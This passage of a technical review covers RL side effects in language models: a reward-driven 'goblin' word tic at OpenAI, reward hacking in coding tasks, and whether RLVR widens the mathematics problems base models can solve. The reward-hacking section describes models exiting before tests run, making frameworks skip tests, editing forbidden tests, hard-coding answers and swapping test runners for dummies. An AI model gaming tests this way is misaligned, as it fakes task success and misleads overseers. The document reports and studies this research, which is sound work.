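Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 and were concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", had a prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere, a difference of 4.4 nats. That difference reflects both training and the prompt, which would have encouraged whimsical metaphors in any model.

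OpenAI's staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same tasks. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The designers wanted playfulness, but the reward also favored one particular sign of it. The reward model that favored requests for advice in Reddit summaries had the same kind of error.

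Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Equal proportional increases are equal in nats, as one would expect if training had raised the word's score by a similar amount everywhere and had barely tied the change to the prompt. The word remained far less common in ordinary conversations because it started from a much lower level there.

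OpenAI thinks its own data then reinforced the habit. RL made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and developers used some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to use them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

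A loop like this can compound modest changes into a large one. If five successive models each multiplied a word's frequency by 2.75, the fifth would use it 157 times as often as the model before the first, a gain of 5.1 nats. No single step would look alarming, and a KL penalty measured from each new starting policy would reflect only that step's change. The actual total is unknown because OpenAI has not published word frequencies for its pretrained models or a full series across versions.

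OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to limit these mentions.

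## Exploits of tests and graders in coding tasks

When developers use RL to train a model to write code, the reward usually comes from running tests on that code. Code can pass the tests without doing the task, and in several training runs such exploits went from rare to routine. An exploit can spread only if the grader accepts it, whereas a word like o3's "watchers" can spread just because it appears in correct answers.

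### How code passes without solving the task

A test runs a program on some input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests cover only a few inputs, so a program can pass by returning stored results without computing them. A model that can also edit files or run commands may be able to change the test, end the run before any test fails, or find the expected results in the environment.

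Researchers usually detect exploits with a second set of tests that the policy can't access. Code that passes the first set and fails the second may be an exploit, or it may contain a bug that the first set missed. In *Investigating reward hacking*, a report by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, many of the apparent exploits in an RL run were genuine attempts that contained bugs.

An exploit, like a single odd word, can be short enough for RL to find easily. It may need only a few unusual tokens in an otherwise ordinary program.

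### Two exploits that spread at OpenAI

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe exploits that the company's most advanced model at the time learned during RL, where its task was to change a code repository so that all the tests passed. Two of the exploits worked almost everywhere. One used a bug to exit the environment before all the tests had run, and the other triggered an error that made the test framework skip tests. Each spread to nearly every training environment soon after it emerged, and dropped off quickly once the researchers fixed the bug behind it. Other exploits worked only on particular problems, such as writing placeholder code where the tests were weak.

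Exploits that work on every problem probably spread quickly during training because each problem reinforces the same few lines of code, while learning an honest solution to one problem helps the policy much less with the next.

In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a weaker model that could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid its edits. The cheating rate rose steadily during RL, and the model often wrote out its plan before cheating. They point out that once a model has written that a task looks hard and that it might skip some tests, an exploit may be a more likely continuation than an honest fix. An exploit can therefore be rare overall but common after a certain thought, so RL can make the exploit common just by making that thought more likely.

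The spread of these exploits shows how fast RL reinforces something that works, not how rare they were in the pretrained model. Both rely on standard features of a programming language, so their pieces surely appeared in the ordinary code the model was trained on.

### What Anthropic's model knew before RL

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when RL teaches it to exploit tests. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits either by describing them in the prompt or by training it, before RL, on synthetic documents about them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses the same two set-ups with smaller models.

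Anthropic's experiment therefore can't show that RL would have found the exploits on its own. Some second-hand evidence suggests it would have struggled. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* says that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without the documents or the prompt.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of the documents in a reproduction with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained each of four models, two Olmo and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts describing three exploits. Afterwards, the models mentioned the exploits in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7%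 before.

The models had information about the exploits but hardly used them. On coding tasks whose prompts didn't describe the exploits, the original models never exploited the tests, and the models trained on the documents did so at an extremely low rate, just often enough to observe.

RL then made the exploits routine in both runs of both Olmo models, but in neither GPT-OSS model. When the prompt instead described the exploits and included a request not to use them, all four models still learned them under most settings of the KL penalty.

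Golechha and colleagues also had to encourage exploration in the runs that relied on documents alone. They sampled more attempts at each problem and let a single update raise an unlikely token's probability by more. This suggests that the exploits' low starting rate had held those runs back.

### Runs that found exploits unaided, and runs that did not

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RL finds exploits without such help. The model must combine several given numbers into a target number. It returns two files, one with its answer and one with the test, so it can earn the reward by doing the arithmetic, by disabling the test, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. Of eight models trained directly with RL, only two learned to exploit the set-up, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

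Each run sampled at least 120,000 attempts, so an exploit with a steady rate of one in 10,000 would have turned up about a dozen times. The six models may have written a few exploits that honest solutions then replaced, or none at all.

Khalifa and colleagues next fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. Of these, 1.2%, or nearly 190, contained exploits that o4-mini had devised unprompted. At first, the fine-tuned models still almost never exploited the test, but under RL several began to do so within 100 steps, and two ended with exploit rates above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero throughout. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was one of the two with rates above 96%. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from its fine-tuning data, its rate stayed near zero through the same RL, and it solved more problems honestly than under any other condition.

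The examples may also have determined which exploit became dominant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on o4-mini's solutions, nearly always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with RL alone, always changed the target. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

EleutherAI had similar difficulty with two Qwen 3 models. Across many variants of RL, the models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Lack of ability wasn't the main obstacle. After fine-tuning on examples of some exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of a different set when asked to look. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request,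 though one kind appeared only after fine-tuning.

Yudelson and Ivanov had more success with RL alone. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a varied set of exploitable programming environments without telling either model about any exploit. Both found their first exploits fairly easily, with the help of a training schedule that encouraged exploration. In one environment, both models replaced the programs that ran the tests with dummies that always reported success. This passed all the tests, although the designers thought they had varied them enough that no single exploit could. In another environment, Kimi found no exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that its training may have been poorly tuned, and it had started with a lower tendency to exploit.

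GPT-OSS-120b failed to learn exploits in Golechha and colleagues' experiment even after reading thousands of documents about them, but it learned other exploits in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment without any documents. The most likely reason is that the environments differed. Golechha and colleagues' tasks had three specific loopholes, while Yudelson and Ivanov's had many, and a model that has learned an easy exploit in one environment may try something similar in another. A model's failure to learn exploits in one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence about what it would find in others.

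### Rates before and after training

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments, then tested it on new programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so in practice a model can pass only by using an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues trained their models on the arithmetic game, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared 13 models on longer tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code.

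| Model and test | First rate | Second rate | What separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, impossible tasks (Khursheed and colleagues) | 3% | 38% | RL |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval (Khalifa and colleagues) | 4% | 41% | Fine-tuning on data with 1.2% exploits, then RL |
| Qwen3-8B, HumanEval (Khalifa and colleagues) | 3% | 17% | RL, after the same fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, longer jobs (Thaman) | 0.6% | 13.9% | Two different training pipelines |

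These rates increased by factors of 6 to 23, or 1.7 to 3.1 nats. Picking an exploit whenever one appeared among 25 samples from the first model would match or exceed any of these increases. All the starting rates were far too high to count as "almost never".

The gpt-oss-20b figures are the cleanest evidence because they compare one model before and after RL. However, OpenAI had already trained the starting model with RL, so its 3% exploit rate isn't that of a purely pretrained model. The exploit rate rose only slightly on two other sets of tasks.

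The HumanEval rates are the share of solutions passing the visible tests that a language model judged to be exploits. This share could rise even if a model wrote no more exploits, because training on the arithmetic game might have made it worse at honest programming, so that fewer honest solutions passed. Still, some general tendency seems to have carried over, since the models had learned to disable a test in training but stored the visible answers on HumanEval.

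Thaman's comparison has the largest ratio between exploit rates but the weakest link to RL. R1-Zero and V3 share a pretrained model, but R1-Zero was not trained from V3. Fine-tuning on examples may have made V3 less likely to exploit than the pretrained model was, in which case the comparison overstates what RL added. Thaman calls it observational for this reason. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, are far enough apart to show a real difference between the two models. Across the four kinds of job, the rates run from 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 and from 12% to 16% for R1-Zero. V3's separate rates are weak evidence, because its overall interval is about what two exploits in 275 evaluations would give.

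On harder versions of the same jobs, V3's exploit rate rises to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%, so R1-Zero's rate is less than 6 times V3's, down from 23 times. The harder versions had the same loopholes but were more difficult to complete honestly. How rare an exploit is before training therefore depends on the task as well as the model. Models trained with RL also don't always have a high exploit rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included RL, exploited none of the standard jobs and 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones, respectively.

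### Why the starting rate does not fix the onset

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that coding exploits with higher starting rates often do not take over sooner. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), which tested secretly rewarded keywords instead of code, found that those with higher starting rates tended to take over sooner.

Deng and colleagues ran RL 325 times on programming problems with two small Qwen3 models, drawing more than 19 million attempts. They defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were exploits. Some policies with higher starting exploit rates took much longer to reach onset than policies with lower ones. Onset also varied widely among runs from a single starting policy when they changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem. Even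 repeated runs with identical settings had different onsets.

Exploits tended to begin at an earlier training step in runs with more attempts per problem. If one in 1,000 of a policy's attempts contains an exploit, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including at least one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. But the runs with 64 attempts per problem also sampled four times as many attempts per step as those with 16, so exploits that began at an earlier step may not have begun after fewer total attempts.

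Exploits also began earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems together late in training, when few legitimate solutions compete with the exploits.

Their simulator, SimHack, shows how such effects can add up. For each problem it starts from the measured log-odds of an exploit and of a correct solution, and adds an offset that represents what RL has changed so far. At each step, it draws outcomes from the current probabilities and updates the offset:

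new offset = (1 + ηa) × old offset + ηb

Here η is the learning rate, and a and b depend on the outcomes for every problem in the batch. Because of the b term, an exploit that succeeds on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. Exposure, the measure Lyu and colleagues used for language-model judges, does not account for this effect across problems.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger model's median onset under eight training set-ups, with an average error of 11%. Using five real runs to predict the median of five others with the same set-up gave an error of 24%, so chance accounts for much of the variation in onset.

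In one of the two environments, a program earned full reward if it passed the example tests printed in the problem. At the start of training, buggy programs that happened to pass only the examples were fairly common, and programs that hard-coded the examples' answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded programs came to dominate. A buggy program passes by luck, so reinforcing it does little to help on the next problem, whereas hard-coding works wherever the examples are visible. An exploit that works across problems can evidently become dominant even if it is rare at first.

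### Estimating exploits too rare to count

As exploits become rarer, measuring their rate by counting them in samples requires a lot of compute well before they are too rare for RL to find. In 2026, EleutherAI tried to estimate these lower rates with importance sampling.

The method splits a model's output into the opening words of its reasoning, y, and everything after them. The probability of an exploit is a sum over all possible openings:

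P(exploit) = Σ p(y) × P(exploit | y)

where p(y) is the model's probability of the opening. If exploits are rare, nearly every opening drawn from the model leads to honest code. EleutherAI therefore drew openings from a second model, with probabilities q(y), that wrote exploit-related reasoning much more often. The model under study continued from each opening, and the estimate was

P(exploit) ≈ (1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

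Here m is the number of openings drawn, and Eᵢ is 1 if the continuation from opening yᵢ was a working exploit and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q gives less weight to openings that the second model writes often and the first rarely writes. The estimate is exactly right on average if q is above zero wherever p is. Its average under q is Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × P(exploit | y), and q cancels to leave the first sum.

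The model under study was GPT-OSS-20b. For the second model, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of it on exploits without reasoning, then had the copy reason. Its reasoning leaned towards exploits but still resembled the original model's. Its five-word openings had an average log-probability of −15.8 nats under GPT-OSS-20b, compared with −28.8 for openings that Claude wrote, and they led to exploits 4.1% of the time instead of 0.5%.

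EleutherAI then trained GPT-OSS-20b on a separate set of exploits, using supervised fine-tuning rather than RL, and compared the estimates with direct counts as training went on.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 6.6 × 10⁻² |
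| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was nearly 100,000 times too low, an error of 11.5 nats. The measured rate is based on only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, so it could be several times too high, but not 100,000 times. For an RL run of ten million attempts, the expected number of exploits would be 0.03 based on the estimate and about 2,900 based on the measured rate. The later estimates were also noisy, and one was above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

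The second model had been sampling the wrong kind of reasoning. EleutherAI searched the reasoning that preceded real exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". None of these words appeared before three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, or before 62.5% of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15. By checkpoint 44, the share without such words had fallen to 17%. Most early exploits looked like accidents, in which the model reasoned about the problem normally and then happened to write code that exploited the test. But a model can exploit a test on purpose without using any of these words, so the search may overcount accidents.

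Missing this route can make the estimate far too low. Suppose, as an invented example, that once in a billion attempts the original model opens with a plan to cheat and then always exploits the test, while after ordinary openings it exploits the test three times in 10,000. The true rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from ordinary openings. If the second model writes an ordinary opening only once in a million draws, a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will be about 10⁻⁹. Averaged over many samples, the estimate is still correct, because an ordinary opening would carry a weight of about a million. But seeing one lead to an exploit would take about three billion draws from the second model, compared with about 3,300 from the original.

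Direct sampling found no examples of four more complicated kinds of exploit before checkpoint 25. The estimated rate at the first checkpoint was 1.7 × 10⁻¹². Zero hits in 64 attempts at each of 62 problems shows only that the rate was below about one in 1,300, so the estimate could be right or wrong by many orders of magnitude. At checkpoint 25, the estimated rate was 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ and the measured rate was 9.9 × 10⁻⁴.

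The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which exploits later exceeded 10% of attempts from ten in which they did not. The simplest alternative, the log-probability of a sample exploit, did no better than chance. However, eight of the ten cases that stayed at or below 10% were easy to tell apart because they came from models trained on other material.

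Exploits may also begin as accidents under RL, but this is an open question. It is plausible because an accidental exploit earns the same reward as a deliberate one. Golechha and colleagues saw something similar in RL runs with a KL penalty, where models reasoned about solving the problem honestly and then wrote an exploit. But the prompts in those runs had described the exploits, and only a few runs compared different penalties.

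### Which exploits were new and which were merely rare

Where researchers measured the starting rate, exploits were rare but not absent. The lowest measured rate was about three in 10,000, for GPT-OSS-20b at its first checkpoint. At that rate, an ordinary RL run of 100,000 attempts would produce about 30 exploits to reinforce. The prompts contained enough information to work out the exploit, so the rate would probably be lower without those hints.

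Golechha and colleagues' original models come closest to showing new exploits, since they were never observed using the three exploits before exposure to documents describing them. But after that exposure the models used the exploits very rarely, and RL then made them more common. In Countdown-Code, models that had not learned to exploit the test through RL alone learned to do so when their training also included examples from o4-mini. Neither experiment shows RL producing an exploit that the starting policy would never have written.

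When Yudelson and Ivanov's models replaced the programs that ran the tests, they may have produced outputs that the original models, before reinforcement learning, almost never sample. Their designers hadn't foreseen this exploit, but that is weak evidence of how likely the original models were to write it. The models had also practised simpler exploits by then, which may have made this one far more likely than it was at the start. Sampling the original models many times in the same environment would show whether they ever did it. If they never did, importance sampling could lower the upper bound on the exploit's probability, but the samples would have to include responses whose openings give no hint of cheating.

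## Mathematics problems the base model did not solve

A coding exploit may take only a few unusual tokens, while a solution to a competition mathematics problem takes hundreds of tokens and is usually ruined by one wrong step. If RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) taught models to solve problems that their base models had failed thousands of times, that would be a large and useful change. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether this happens. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples solves a problem.

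### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models often solve more problems than their RL-trained versions if both get enough attempts. For mathematics, they compared pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained by GRPO. They drew 128 samples per problem on most test sets and 1,024 on two harder ones. One of the harder sets was AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an American school competition, all with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

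With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The same pattern held for programming and visual problems.

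An invented example shows how the pass@k curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of attempts. After RL, the policy solves each of 70 problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 30. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 63%, but pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 70%.

Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 training problems and 821 new ones from the same collection:

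| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss on new problems is about 43 of the 821, and it took time to develop. It did not occur with every RL algorithm. When Yue and colleagues compared six in the same set-up, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three scored slightly above the base model.

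Coverage fell even on the training problems, perhaps partly because the run sampled each one so few times. With 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, 450 steps give about 230 attempts per training problem, close to the 256 samples used in the test. A solution that the base model finds once in 1,000 attempts would have had a 79% chance of never appearing during training if its probability stayed the same. The run could find much rarer solutions only if training on other problems made them more likely.

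Yue and colleagues made the stronger claim that all the reasoning paths of the RL-trained models already exist in the base model's distribution. On AIME 2024, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of a programming test, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, including one the starting model missed. They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, using 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems. The perplexities of these solutions were at the low end of the range for the base model's own solutions.

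This shows that the trained model's solutions were not unusual on average. It is weak evidence for a claim about all reasoning paths, because it covers only two problems and an average over hundreds of tokens can hide a few very unlikely ones.

### What a solved problem can hide

A model can get an AIME problem right by luck. Guessing uniformly from 0 to 999 gives a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the 12 of 30 problems whose answers the base model occasionally guessed without reasoning. The base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18.

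They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of these problems. Excluding one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the RL-trained model for four of six. On the hardest solvable school arithmetic problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25, respectively.

It is not always clear whether a solution is valid or lucky, even in one of the base-model solutions printed as correct. The problem asks how many residents of a town own four particular things. The model uses a sound method and finds the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the correct answer of 73 by luck.

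Given enough attempts, a base model could in principle write any solution, so the claim that RL stays within the base model's abilities means little without a stated number of attempts (k). A large k also exceeds the number of samples most users would ever draw, so a problem can count as "within reach" of a model even if almost nobody would see the model solve it.

Pass@k also counts correct answers regardless of the method used. For example, the base model might find a number by trying cases, while the trained model derives it with an algebraic argument that the base model almost never uses. Both get credit for the problem, so the comparison shows no change. To detect new methods, researchers would have to sort many correct solutions by approach. Yue and colleagues checked whether solutions were valid but did not sort them this way.

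### Longer training and a count of gains and losses

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, argued instead that RLVR can substantially expand what a model solves, and that base models catch up mainly in areas where their earlier training was already strong. Their method trains for much longer than usual, and a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains how. In ordinary runs with a KL penalty, the penalty grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model. It eventually outweighs the reward, and progress stalls after a few hundred steps. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser.

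Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who included four of ProRL's eight authors, retested ProRL in *The Invisible Leash* by comparing trained models with their starting models question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. The mathematics comparisons in the first six rows below used 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question. Comparisons in other subjects mostly used 1,024 or 2,048, with up to 16,384 for logic puzzles.

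| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| Open Vision Reasoner 7B (visual mathematics) | 781 | 3 | 4 |

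Losses exceed gains in every row, but in some rows the difference could be due to chance. A question that a model solves on average once in 8,192 attempts has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 8,192 samples. Testing the same model twice would therefore produce both "gains" and "losses", in equal numbers on average. This sampling noise could easily explain the differences in the last three rows. It could not explain those in the ProRL rows, although it may account for some of the individual gains there.

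ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so these counts do not compare ProRL with a purely pretrained model. Version 2 gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics. In mathematics, it gained nine questions and lost 62.

ProRL's best results were on logic puzzles, including some that its developers had identified as hard for the starting model. On a difficult graph-colouring task, version 1 solved 96% of the puzzles in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks (pattern puzzles in one dimension, planning with boxes, and colouring graphs with 20 points), ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of samples. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts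 ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

Longer training let the model solve some new questions, but it lost the ability to solve far more. Adding steps also eventually stops helping. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps, ProRL's gains diminished and performance stagnated or began to fall. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, instead draws more attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues had tried a small version of this, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

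### Why RL gives up solutions

Ordinary RLVR maximises the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It gives a policy no extra reward for keeping a second way to solve a problem, or for solving a problem that other attempts usually fail to solve.

Less varied sampling explains part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, until its token choices were as varied as the base model's. Coverage rose slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also tried a weak KL penalty, which discourages the trained model from diverging from the base model. The score on one attempt stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower, and they did not explain why.

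Supervised fine-tuning of the same network avoided this loss, so the loss does not come from a limit of the network. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems with RL and with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the RL-trained version solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt each, and the fine-tuned version solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the RL-trained version solved 55.1%, the base model 63.2% and the fine-tuned version 66.9%. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Supervised training has an advantage here because the model can copy methods from solutions it did not write.

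Another remedy is to train directly on the best of several attempts. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, analyse this objective. An attempt's credit is the amount by which it is expected to beat the best of K − 1 others. If rewards are 1 or 0 and the policy solves the problem with probability p, a correct attempt beats the others only when they all fail, so its credit is

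(1 − p)^(K − 1)

With K = 8, a correct answer earns a reward of 0.008 on a problem the policy solves half the time and 0.93 on one it solves 1% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems the policy rarely solves, and soon stops improving the policy's accuracy on problems it already solves.

Takashiro and colleagues subtract a further baseline to make the updates less noisy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average pass@256 by 5.2% over an earlier method with the same kind of objective, and also did better than GRPO. Both comparisons are between training methods, so they do not show that a policy solves more problems than its base model.

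### A few tokens carry most of the gain

*Sparse but Critical* compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by RL and found marked changes at few token positions. Even at those positions, only about 5% of the more heavily changed model's top choices had a probability below 0.01 under the base model.

The same work tested whether these few positions matter. The base model generated solutions to AIME 2024 problems, but the token came from one of two trained models wherever the two models' predictions diverged by more than a set amount. Using the model that training had changed less, replacing about 38 tokens per solution raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching that model's own accuracy. Using the other, replacing about 280 tokens raised it to over 44%. In the reverse test, replacing about 29 tokens in the first trained model's solutions with the base model's tokens lowered accuracy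 to about 8%. Most of these replacements looked reasonable to a reader.

These are small shares of each solution, at 4% and 8%, but their combined improbability could be large. If 5% of the 280 tokens had base probabilities below 0.01, those 14 tokens alone would have a joint probability below 10⁻²⁸. So even if RL rarely promotes an unlikely token, the trained model can still write solutions that the base model would almost never write word for word.

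In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a similar swap to compare several explanations of the gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Their hybrid used the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' top choices differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

| How Qwen3-4B wrote its solutions | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
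|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Hybrid, with the RL-trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model made to write "Wait" at fixed trigger points | 4.5% | 20.8% |

The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and recovered 90.5% of the gain on one attempt, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. All its solutions began with "Alright", and that word alone recovered 35% of the gain, but the later choices contributed more. In the successful solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined, about three quarters of the hybrid's textual changes were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were "Wait" or similar markers of reflection. Forcing the base model to write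 "Wait" by rule made it perform worse, presumably because this interrupted reasoning that was going well.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that RL merely sharpens the base model's distribution. They sampled from that distribution raised to the fourth power, so that a solution 10 times as likely as another became 10,000 times as likely. This raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, from 71.1% to 73.5%, far below the trained model's 84.4%. It did not consistently improve accuracy on AIME. The approximate sampler may partly explain these results, because it more often failed to give a final answer within the length limit, in 22% of AIME solutions instead of 12%.

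Sharpening makes the base model's most likely outputs even more likely, including its most common mistakes. RL should differ because it reinforces outputs that the checker accepts, so it can make a correct solution more likely even when the base model ranks it low.

With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the 120 problems, the RL-trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model is less certain, with an interval from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The trained model had evidently learned choices that were useful on problems it seldom solved, so a low pass@256 can understate what it learned. However, the hybrid runs both models at every token, and its successes don't show that RL created solutions unavailable to the base model.

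### Two opening tokens

For some models, the opening matters much more than the 35% that Zhang and colleagues found. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first token was a full stop and two line breaks, and the second was "Okay". This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above its RL-trained version's 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

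They found these cues without using correct answers. They listed 20 openings the base model was already fairly likely to write, sampled solutions after each, and picked the opening whose solutions most often agreed on the final answer.

In Wang and colleagues' training runs, RL made the same cues more likely. The probability of the "Okay" opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65, or 1.5 nats, and that of "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58, or 2.7 nats. The base and trained models' predictions differed most at the first two positions and little afterwards. These openings were common before training, so RL could easily sample them. Two tokens thus account for a large gain in accuracy without any rare output.

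The increase in the "Okay" cue does not fully explain the gain in accuracy. If 65% of Olmo's answers began with "Okay", 78% of those were right, and accuracy after other openings stayed the same, overall accuracy would be only a little over 60%. RL probably made other useful openings more common too, since the base model reached the trained model's accuracy when it continued openings that the trained model had written.

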